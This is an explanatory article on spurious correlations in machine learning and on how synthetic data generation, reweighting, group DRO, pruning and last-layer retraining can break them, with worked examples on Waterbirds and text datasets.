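# Using controllable synthetic data to keep spurious correlations out of machine learning

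## What a spurious correlation is and what a data generator can change

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between the answer a model should give and a property of the input that should not decide it. The link holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. The stock example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails on a cow at the beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a more worrying case, in which a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions.

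Synthetic data offers one way to address the problem. Someone who generates images or sentences with a program or a generative model can decide which properties occur together, rather than accept the combinations that turn up in collected data. They can therefore break an accidental link while keeping the one that matters.

### Two thousand birds

Suppose someone has collected 2,000 photographs of birds to train a model to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the birds appear in their usual surroundings, so few pictures show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

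| Group | Collected photographs | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 950 | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 0% |
| Landbird on land | 950 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 0% |
| All | 2,000 | 95% |

The *label*, written Y, is the answer the model has to give, either waterbird or landbird. The *core feature* is the bird's body (its bill, feet and plumage), which the designer wants the model to use to predict the label. The background is a *nuisance factor*, written B, a property that should not decide the label. A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one value of the nuisance factor, so there are four groups here.

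The rule in the last column labels a photograph "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" otherwise. It gets 1,900 of the 2,000 photographs right and misclassifies all 100 in the two small groups. A model that has learned such a rule from the correlation has learned a *shortcut*, which is Geirhos and colleagues' term for a decision rule that succeeds on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. A spurious correlation in the photographs does not always lead to a shortcut in the model, because a model trained on them may still learn to identify birds by their bills.

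Average accuracy hides all this, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*. They compute the accuracy in each group separately and take the lowest:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ examples in g)

The background rule scores 0% on this measure. A rule that judged every body correctly would score 100%.

The numbers in the table are rounded from a real dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests, with 95% of each kind on its usual background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group, where a rule based only on the background would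 have scored zero. Text datasets can have the same problem. In one about whether one sentence contradicts another, the crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody", and a language model that averaged 82.5% scored 65.7% on its worst group.

These are 2019 figures for ordinary training, and better methods exist. Group DRO, developed by Sagawa and colleagues, trains a model to reduce its error on the worst group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% worst-group accuracy for group DRO on Waterbirds. The method requires a group label for every training image.

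### Why a background and a bill both predict the label

Water in the picture predicts "waterbird", and so do webbed feet. The causes behind the two links differ.

A *confounder* is a third variable that influences both the nuisance factor and the label. If half the photographers worked on the coast and half in the woods, the site would determine both which birds they photographed and what was in the background. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give an example from product reviews. Book reviewers may be more positive than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also be more likely to mark a review as helpful. Positive wording would then be correlated with helpful votes because the type of product influences both.

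A *selection effect* arises from how examples get into the dataset. An editor who keeps a picture of a duck only if a pond is visible creates a correlation between ducks and ponds. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many reviews, but most romantic comedies do, genre will predict the score inside the collection even if it does not outside.

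Unlike the background, the bird's body is a *cause of the label*. An annotator looks at the bill and the feet and writes "waterbird", so changing the body changes the correct label, but replacing the pond with a car park does not.

The label can also influence the nuisance factor, as when a bird is at a pond because it is a duck. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider this mechanism alongside confounding and selection. In the general case they consider, the mechanism that produced a correlation can't be identified from the observed data alone. Someone who knows how the data came about has to specify it, though Kaur and colleagues think this is easier than providing a full causal diagram.

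Even a complete diagram would not show which links to call spurious. Statisticians use the word for any correlation between two variables that have no causal relationship. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the machine learning literature and found very few papers that used the word this way. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held up on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it would harm someone. These criteria can lead to different answers. The tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious to a statistician, yet a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to decide which correlations are spurious, given how the model will be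 used. In the bird example, the designer decides that the model should not rely on the background, perhaps because the model will have to work in zoos.

### Why ordinary training does not sort them out

Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its average error on the training examples. That error depends on the model's answers and contains no information about causes.

Without the 100 photographs that break the pattern, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. The background rule and the body rule are then both right on all 1,900 remaining pictures, so their training error is identical. They also score the same on any test picture from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version with stars and moons, where each shape appeared only in certain corners of the image. A simple network learned the corners, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when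 they moved the shapes around. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports the corresponding experiment on Waterbirds, with training on only the two large groups. Group DRO did far worse there, as expected, because it relies on examples that break the correlation and none were left.

With the 100 photographs back in, the body rule is more accurate, 100% against 95%, but training often fails to find it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show why in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using a case small enough to analyse. Each example is a list of 300 numbers. One equals the label exactly, another agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large, and the other 298 are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 such examples reached 100% accuracy on them, but it scored below 40%, worse than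 chance, on test data where the large number agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

The model relied on the shortcut because of how training sets its weights, the multipliers it applies to each number. When a linear rule can separate the data perfectly, this kind of training moves towards the solution that keeps every example safely on the right side with the smallest weights overall. The shortcut was a large number, so it needed only a small weight. The model therefore used it for most examples and got the exceptions right by fitting their noise, which doesn't help with new examples. A background that fills most of a picture may well have the same effect as the large number.

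Puli and colleagues conclude that the training objective is partly to blame when a model relies on a spurious correlation. They propose objectives that push the model towards the same margin of safety on every example, and they prove for their linear case that a model with equal margins uses only the perfect feature. Changing the objective can therefore still help after a designer has fixed the data.

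Larger models have not removed the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. Their hardest test, UrbanCars, uses composed pictures of a city car or a country car. The two nuisance factors are the background, which is urban or rural, and a nearby urban or rural object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so there are eight groups of pictures. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general recognition test, but its correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on a test with one nuisance factor and 0.05 on UrbanCars.

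The training data mattered more consistently. The size of the training set still had a correlation of 0.41 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, and models trained on a curated set of about two billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation. The averages don't fully support this because they combine models with different architectures, but their comparisons between matched models also tend to favour curated and larger sets.

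### What a generator adds

A *generator* is any process that makes training examples to specification. Its *factors* are the variables the designer can set, here the kind of bird and the background. The designer chooses the factors' joint distribution, which is how often each combination occurs.

In the collected photographs, half the birds are waterbirds, but among the 1,000 pictures with water the share is 950. As probabilities, P(Y = waterbird) = 0.5 while P(Y = waterbird | B = water) = 0.95. A designer with a generator can impose

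P(Y | B) = P(Y)

for every label and every background, so that knowing the background gives no information about the label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) adopts the same target: train for low error under a distribution in which the label and the troublesome attribute are uncorrelated.

For the birds, this means 500 images in each of the four groups. Of the 1,000 images with water, 500 now show waterbirds, the same 0.5 share as in the whole set. The background rule gets 1,000 of the 2,000 images right, or 50%. Its worst-group accuracy is still 0%, because it gets every image wrong in the same two groups. But relying on the background alone no longer helps a model in training, since it would do no better than chance. The bird's body still predicts the label in every group.

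Setting the background without regard to the bird is an intervention that also removes the original link, whether the coast or the editor produced it. Someone with only the collected photographs could equalise the groups by discarding all but 200 pictures or by counting the rare ones many times, but both methods have statistical drawbacks. Sagawa and colleagues used their control over the generator to balance their own test set, so that each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. They note that they could do this only for Waterbirds, "because we control the generation process".

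Generators come in four main kinds:

- A program or grammar assembles examples from explicit rules, like a script that pastes birds onto backgrounds or a grammar that produces arithmetic problems.
- A rendering engine, such as Blender or Unreal Engine, draws images of a three-dimensional scene in which the designer has placed the objects, the lights and the camera.
- A text template is a sentence with slots, such as "The [animal] stood by the [place]", that a program fills from lists.
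- A learned generative model, such as an image or language model, produces new examples from a description or from part of an existing example.

The first three follow their instructions literally, which helps with labels as well as balance. Nikolenko (2019), in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, points out that a rendered scene comes with pixel-perfect labels, because the program that drew each object also has a record of where it is. However, rendered images do not look exactly like real ones. A learned model can produce richer material. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses one to generate entirely new surroundings around an object.

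Writers differ on how much of this counts as synthetic data. Nikolenko separates synthetic data from augmentation, the modification of real examples, but admits that the line is blurry. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) counts both as synthetic data. Waterbirds is a borderline case because its birds and landscapes are real but a script paired them.

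### Only the listed factors, and only if the generator obeys

The equation P(Y | B) = P(Y) constrains only B. Suppose that 90% of the waterbird cut-outs show spread wings, compared with 10% of the landbird cut-outs, and that the designer didn't consider wing pose. All four groups still hold 500 images. A rule that predicts the label from the wings alone scores 90% overall and, if the poses are spread evenly over the backgrounds, 90% in every group. Worst-group accuracy then doesn't reveal the reliance on wings, because the groups are defined by the same factors that the designer balanced.

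Similarly, when *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the small groups of Waterbirds but kept the group definitions the same, worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most existing methods. One response is to search for factors that nobody listed. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses one model to caption every image and another to extract the objects, descriptions and settings that the captions mention. It then looks for spurious links between these and the answers of the model under test. It would miss any factor that the captions leave out.

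B in the equation has to stand for all the listed nuisance factors jointly, because balancing each one separately is not enough. In the toy example of Geirhos and colleagues, stars appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. If the corners are equally common, neither height nor left-right position alone gives any information about the shape, but the two together determine it.

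The generator also has to produce what the designer asked for. A pasting script will put a duck in a forest, but an image model trained mostly on pictures of ducks on ponds may add a pond. Suppose it does so in 100 of the 500 pictures meant to show a waterbird on land. The set then has 600 waterbirds on water and 400 on land, along with 500 landbirds on each. The background rule is now right on 1,100 of the 2,000 images, or 55%, instead of the 50% a designer would calculate from the requests alone, so part of the old correlation is back.

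## How far cleaning collected data can go

A generator can put back part of the correlation it should remove, so a designer might reasonably try to repair the collected data first. Collected photographs look like the ones the model will be used on, and repairing the set may only require dropping some pictures and giving others more weight. The best such methods now reach about 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They struggle with correlations that nobody has listed and with combinations that rarely occur in the data. The trouble with unlisted correlations is clearest in text, because any word may be correlated with the label.

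### Small biases in large datasets

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set a very strict standard for language data. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means P(y | x) = 0.5 for every word x. A model then has to combine words to find the label, which Gardner and colleagues regard as the core of understanding language.

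Even if a task meets this standard, the people who collect data for it will introduce biases. Gardner and colleagues model a bias as a habit of rejecting certain examples. Suppose a collector draws film reviews from an unbiased pool, where half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Whenever a negative review contains "amazing", the collector throws it away with probability r and draws another. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles what many human biases do to a dataset, not that people think this way.

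Say the collector draws 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews containing "amazing". All the positive ones stay, along with a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones. Replacement draws go through the same filter, so they don't change the proportions. The share of positive reviews among those with the word is then

P(positive | "amazing") = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 1,000 × (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

The share of positive reviews is 0.5 when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. A mild bias of r = 0.1 leaves 1,000 positive and 900 negative reviews, a share of 0.526.

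The number of reviews cancels out of the formula, so collecting more reviews in the same way leaves the expected share at 0.526. The random variation around that share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of occurrences of the word. A larger dataset makes the bias easier to detect, but also gives a model stronger evidence for relying on it. Test data from the same collectors will share the bias, so it won't reveal it.

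A standard significance test can find such words. If p̂ is the observed share of positive reviews among the n that contain the word, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − 0.5) ÷ √(0.25/n)

A one-sided test at the 5% level detects a bias when z is above 1.645, that is, when p̂ exceeds 0.5 + 1.645/(2√n). For 100 occurrences the threshold is 0.582, so the test would usually miss a word with a true share of 0.526. The threshold falls to 0.526 at roughly 980 occurrences. Even then the test detects the bias only about half the time, because the observed share is as likely to be below 0.526 as above it. Detecting it 95% of the time would take about 3,900 occurrences.

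Gardner and colleagues ran the test on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). With three labels, the unbiased share is one third. Testing each of SNLI's roughly 28,000 different words at the 1% level would flag about 280 by chance, so Gardner and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests. This makes the threshold so strict that a word with r = 0.1 in the film-review example would need about 8,900 occurrences to reach it.

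The new test still flagged a very large number of biased words. Earlier studies had ranked words by how strongly they pointed to one label, which picks out words like "nobody", which appears almost only in contradictions. The new test also flagged common words with a slight bias. "For" and "to" had the strongest statistical link to the neutral label, and "there" had the strongest link to entailment. A designer listing nuisance factors would probably not think to include such common words.

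These slight biases seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it with the 50 that had the weakest. The model's average confidence in the label was higher for the strongly linked words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was only 2.2 points. They attribute the smaller difference to the size of the dataset, although they also used a different model for that dataset. They acknowledge that single-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

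Filtering can remove many of these correlations at once, without a list of them. One method keeps the "ambiguous" examples, those on which a model's confidence fluctuates during training. Earlier work had shown that models trained on such examples generalise better, and Gardner and colleagues found far fewer biased words in the ambiguous part of SNLI than in a random sample of the same size. They were still uneasy about discarding whole examples because of one word. If "nobody" occurs almost only in contradictions, filtering may remove nearly every example that contains it, and the model will learn little about the word.

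### Balancing too little or too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that there is a right amount of filtering. Their argument starts with a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner's standard. But a model can get all four phrases right by memorising pairs of words. It may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" by itself.

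Balancing pairs of words as well would require a negative example of "very good", a positive example of "very bad" and so on, until every phrase had both labels and there was nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky demonstrate this with the XOR function, which has the same structure as the four phrases and outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In general, if the longest document has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words removes all the information about the labels. They leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and still leave enough information to learn from, and whether an algorithm could find that level.

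Schwartz and Stanovsky also point to datasets built by *adversarial filtering*, which discards examples that a model solves easily. Newer models typically score much higher on these datasets within a year or two of release. On HellaSWAG, early models scored 47% and later ones reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky see this as an arms race in which larger models find ever subtler correlations. The scores alone don't establish that, since they would also rise if the larger models were better at the task.

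The XOR argument is sound, but it applies to balancing every combination indiscriminately. A designer who balances the background in bird pictures but not the bill keeps the information the model needs. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. They object to relying on it to remove all of them, and to treating every correlation as one that should be removed.

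### Is "amazing" a spurious correlation?

In film reviews, "amazing" usually goes with a positive verdict, which reflects how reviewers tend to write. Gardner and colleagues count this correlation as spurious because a competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They grant that using the correlation helps if the aim is just to classify reviews accurately, but they want to remove it when the aim is a machine that understands how people express sentiment.

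Schwartz and Stanovsky would let models keep learning default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. Writers leave much of the context unstated, and readers use these defaults to fill the gaps. A model without them would have no basis for an answer when the text didn't settle the matter. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather add training examples with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that the model learns when a default doesn't apply, and let it decline to answer when its confidence is low. The exception is social stereotypes, which they do want to discourage models from using as defaults.

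Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, takes a third position, illustrated with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also easy to imagine a group of reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as an insult. Eisenstein therefore considers the pizza correlation the one to remove.

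He also shows how unnatural a dataset would have to be to meet Gardner's standard. In his small artificial grammar, a positive review can say that the food was great or that it wasn't disappointing. Writers would have to choose the negated version exactly half the time, in both positive and negative reviews, for neither the adjectives nor the negations to correlate with the label. A larger grammar adds more such conditions. A correlation between a word and the label therefore doesn't prove that anyone was biased, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a threat.

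Gardner and colleagues' own results support this. In the task of deciding which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, one of the strongest correlations they found involved "have" followed by "of". They didn't count it as an artifact, because it reflects modern English grammar, in which "of" almost never attaches to "have". For someone preparing training data, Eisenstein's criterion is more useful, because it separates correlations likely to fail elsewhere from those likely to hold. Gardner and colleagues' standard makes more sense for a test set that checks whether a model can handle "not amazing".

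Eisenstein's replacement test doesn't settle every case, since changing "not" also reverses many verdicts. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast "not" with a director's name, which has no bearing on whether a review is favourable. Balancing the data so that the name no longer predicts the label should make a model equally accurate whoever directed the film. They found that balancing doesn't equalise accuracy in this way for a word like "not", because the model has to use the word and must still learn how it combines with the rest of the sentence.

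### What the best methods achieve without synthetic data

The most successful methods for repairing collected data focus on a few nuisance factors identified in advance. *Group reweighting* gives examples from small groups more weight in training. The Waterbirds dataset has 3,498 training images of landbirds on land and 56 of waterbirds on land, so each of the 56 needs about 62 times as much weight for the two groups to have equal influence. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to the groups on which the model currently performs worst.

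Group DRO does nearly as well on CelebA as on Waterbirds. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and blond men are rare in the data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on this dataset. Group DRO does less well on CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic online comments. The nuisance factor is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. Accuracy there is 89.9% on average but 69.0% on the worst group.

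*Last-layer retraining* is based on the idea that an ordinary network has learned to detect both the bill and the background, but its final layer puts too much weight on the background. The designer trains the network as usual, freezes everything except the final layer, and retrains that layer on a small held-out set, which in the standard version has the same number of examples from every group. The retraining takes little compute, and only the held-out examples need group labels.

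Some researchers had reported that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the large ones, separately for training and retraining. Retraining improved results significantly only when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training set. Variants that seemed to work without group labels had improved the balance indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. The method therefore depends on having rare examples with which to improve the balance.

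*Data pruning* removes selected examples before training. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a shortcut may depend on very few examples. They drew a line through 100 images (0.2% of the training set) of one class in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When these were the hardest images for a network to classify, the trained network assigned almost all test images of a second class to the first if they had the line. It made almost no such mistakes when the line was on the 100 easiest images instead. The network apparently learns to use the line only from images in which it can't easily recognise the object.

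They therefore pruned the hardest of the examples that contained the nuisance factor. The table gives their results and the figures they list for older methods. MultiNLI is the sentence-pair dataset with the "never" and "nobody" shortcut. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, MultiNLI |
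|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.8% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 86.0% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Training and validation sets | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| Pruning | Training and validation sets | 90.9% | 75.9% |

Mulchandani and Kim describe their results as state of the art. That holds for Waterbirds only because they leave out a stronger version of last-layer retraining, which uses a separate balanced set. On MultiNLI, group DRO still performs better. Still, a designer who knows the nuisance factor and has examples of every group can recover much of the lost accuracy without generating any data.

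### Unknown labels and several shortcuts at once

Someone has to name the nuisance factor and record its value for each example. Alavi (2026) points out in *Peel, Don't Whack* that it generally isn't possible to tell from the training data alone which feature is the nuisance. Methods that work without group labels therefore have to assume something about the shortcut. In *Out of Spuriousity*, for example, Le et al. (2025) extract a smaller network from a trained one and report worst-group accuracy competitive with methods that use labels.

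When a shortcut is strong, a model's errors can reveal the rare groups, because the model quickly learns the examples that fit the shortcut and gets the others wrong. This is commonly assumed to happen, but a weaker shortcut can reduce accuracy without being detectable from the training errors. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to tell men from women in portraits where 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. The network became much less accurate on women with glasses. Yet even when half the men wore glasses, its training errors did not reveal which portraits contained glasses.

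In this case, pruning the hardest examples of each class worked without any group labels. When the shortcut is strong, as on Waterbirds, the hard examples are the ones that break the correlation, so the same rule would mainly remove birds on unusual backgrounds. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how strong the shortcut is before choosing what to prune. *DROP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2025) found that pruning methods designed to save computation can produce highly biased classifiers.

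Deleting examples that contain a spurious pattern may be too late once a network has trained on them. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that after 70 more epochs, or passes through the data, without those examples, networks relied on the pattern about as much as before.

Nuisance factors also tend to occur together, and fixing one can make a model worse on some groups. Alavi analyses this in a simple linear model. Each feature adds its strength to the score for the correct answer if it points toward that answer and subtracts it if it points away. The model is right when the total is above zero.

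This example uses the city and country cars of UrbanCars, with made-up strengths of 1 for the car's body, 2 for the background and 1.5 for the nearby object. The last column gives the totals after the designer has broken the link between the object and the label, so that the model ignores the object.

| Background | Object | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
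| Usual | Unusual | 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Unusual | Usual | 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Before the repair, the model was wrong about cars only when both the background and the object were unusual. Afterwards, it was also wrong about cars with an unusual background and the usual object, because the usual object had previously offset the misleading background. Researchers call this the *Whac-a-Mole* effect.

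Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy in this model never falls as the designer deals with more shortcuts, even though accuracy for individual groups can. The designer doesn't have to deal with every shortcut, only enough of them that the core feature is stronger than the remaining ones combined. In this example, that means breaking both links. Alavi's theory concerns edits that randomise a nuisance factor, but balancing the collected data would have the same effect in the model, since it also makes the factor uninformative. The model is linear and real networks are not, but Alavi reports that deep networks trained on images showed the same pattern.

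### Small and empty groups

Each extra nuisance factor divides the data into more groups. Two labels and one factor with two values make four groups, but two labels and ten such factors make 2,048. That is more than the 2,000 photographs in the bird example, so most groups would hold one photograph or none.

Even with only four groups, some groups can have too few examples. Balancing Waterbirds by discarding images would leave 56 in each group, or 224 of the original 4,795. Reweighting keeps the other images, but the model still has only 56 images of waterbirds on land to learn from. If those 56 happen to share some other property, reweighting will make that property more influential too.

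Reweighting cannot help a group that has no examples. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports a Waterbirds experiment that kept only the two large groups for training. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.7% to 15.1% for last-layer retraining and from 82.2% to 27.6% for group DRO, leaving both below ordinary training, which fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. Each label had only one group left, so giving the groups equal weight only gave the labels equal weight. One existing method, which makes additional training images by removing either the bird or its surroundings and filling in the gap, fell only from 85.7% to 79.1%.

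## Deciding which correlations to keep and which to break

A generator can make new pictures of waterbirds on land, which reweighting cannot do. The designer first has to decide which factors to vary independently of the label and which to leave tied to it. If the designer doesn't vary a nuisance factor, it keeps its accidental correlation with the label, but varying the wrong factor removes information the model needs.

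The first step is a list. For each property that predicts the label in the collected data, the designer asks why it does so and whether that reason will still apply where people use the model. For a bird classifier that will work in zoos, the list might begin like this:

| Factor | Why it predicts the label in the photographs | Will the link hold in a zoo? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill and feet | Annotators identify the bird by them | Yes | Keep |
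| Background | Photographers find birds in their habitats | No | Break |
| Spread wings | Photographers caught more waterbirds in flight | Probably not | Break |
| Body size | The waterbirds in the collection are larger | Yes, if the zoo has similar species | Keep, after checking the species |

Whether to keep or break a correlation depends on how the model will be used. On a website where birdwatchers upload their photographs, most ducks will be on ponds, so a model that ignored the background would misclassify some blurry pictures that the pond could have helped it identify. The designer might accept those errors to avoid mistakes about ducks in car parks.

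### Setting a factor instead of observing it

A causal graph, with arrows running from causes to effects, helps with the "why" column. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, discuss photographs of cows and camels, where the country influences both the landscape and the animal:

country → landscape → colours and textures → picture

country → animal → shape → picture

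The country is a confounder, so the landscape predicts the animal even though no arrow runs between them.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 photographs come from Switzerland, where 90% show a cow and 90% show a pasture. The other 500 come from a country where both figures are 10%. Within each country, whether a photograph shows a cow is independent of whether it shows a pasture. Pastures then appear in 500 photographs, 450 of them Swiss, and 410 of those 500 also show a cow. The probability of a cow after *observing* a pasture is therefore P(cow | pasture) = 410/500 = 0.82.

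Now suppose that someone tosses a coin to choose the landscape for each animal. The country no longer influences the landscape, so about half the pastures have cows on them, the same share as in the whole set. Statisticians call this an *intervention* and write it with a "do":

P(cow | do(pasture)) = P(cow) = 0.5

Ilse and colleagues point out that a real intervention on the landscape would mean moving a cow to a desert. With a generator, the designer only has to change an instruction.

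The animal's body is a cause of the label, so randomizing the body while keeping the old label would produce wrong labels instead of balancing the dataset.

### Reaching balance by weighting or by generation

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call the target of such an intervention the *nuisance-randomised distribution*. With X for the picture, it is

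P(Y) × P(B) × P(X | Y, B)

When the label y is independent of a nuisance z, such as the background, the joint distribution of the label, nuisance and image x is p(y)p(z)p(x | y, z). A generator can sample from this distribution by drawing a label, drawing a background without regard to the label, and then making an image that has both. In collected data, the background depends on the label.

The recipe depends on Puli and colleagues' assumption that only the frequency of each combination of label and background changes between training and use. The distribution of pictures for a given label and background, P(X | Y, B), is assumed to stay the same. Synthetic pictures that look different from real ones violate this assumption.

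A designer can get the distribution from collected data by weighting each example by P(Y) ÷ P(Y | B). In the set of 2,000 bird pictures, half show waterbirds, but only 5% of the pictures with a land background do. Each waterbird on land gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10, and each waterbird on water gets 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. The 50 pictures of waterbirds on land then count as 500, and so do the 950 pictures of waterbirds on water.

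The formula divides by zero when a combination of label and background never occurs. Puli and colleagues rule this out by assuming every combination has some chance of occurring. A generator that takes the label and the background as separate inputs can produce the missing combination, although a learned generator would have to extrapolate if its training data lacked that combination.

Puli and colleagues tested both methods on data where the link between the nuisance and the label was reversed from training to test. Both methods included an extra training step, which the next part explains. For the bird pictures and X-rays, the nuisance was the border of the image, which contains background but little or nothing of the bird or the lungs.

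| Task | Ordinary training | Generation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10% | 68% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 66% | About 50% (chance) | 83% |
| Pneumonia in X-rays | 37% | 41% | 61% |

Reweighting did better on all three tasks. On the coloured digits it reached the highest accuracy possible without using colour. On Waterbirds it came fairly close to the 90% accuracy of a model trained on balanced real images, while generated images were useless for training. Puli and colleagues suspect that the dataset of about 3,500 images was too small. For the X-rays they suggest that the generated images may have depended too little on the nuisance or been too poor in quality. The comparison is from 2021 and is weak evidence about newer image generators, but it shows that getting the proportions right doesn't make up for poor images.

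### When balanced data still gives an unstable model

Even perfectly balancing backgrounds across labels doesn't guarantee that a model will work when the backgrounds change. The background alone no longer predicts the label, but the model may still rely on a feature that combines the background with the object.

Suppose a model can measure only the total brightness of a picture. Waterbirds add 1 to it, landbirds subtract 1, and the background also adds or subtracts some amount. The two kinds of bird appear equally often and against the same mix of backgrounds.

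| Background | Share of pictures | Brightness it adds | Total with a waterbird | Total with a landbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 25% | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Grey wall | 50% | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Lake | 25% | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The best rule available is to answer "waterbird" when the total is above zero. It is right on 75% of the pictures and wrong only on waterbirds in forests and landbirds at lakes. It would always be right in a zoo where every bird sits in front of a grey wall, but always wrong in a zoo that keeps its waterbirds among trees and its landbirds by a lake.

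To exclude such rules, Puli and colleagues require that Y be independent of B given r(X) in the balanced data, where r(X) is the summary of the picture on which the model bases its answer. This means that someone who already has the summary would learn nothing more about the label from the background. Total brightness fails this condition because a total of 1 could come from a waterbird at a wall or a landbird at a lake, and knowing the background would reveal which bird it was.

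The bird's own brightness meets the condition. A model could obtain it by looking only at the bird, or by subtracting the background's brightness from the total. So a model may look at the background if it does so to correct its estimate of the bird's brightness.

Puli and colleagues prove that a predictor based on any summary that meets the condition does at least as well as one that ignores the picture, however the nuisance and the label are related when the predictor is used. Among these summaries, one that carries the most information about the label in the balanced data does at least as well as any other under every such relationship. Performance here is measured by the probabilities the model assigns, not the percentage of correct answers.

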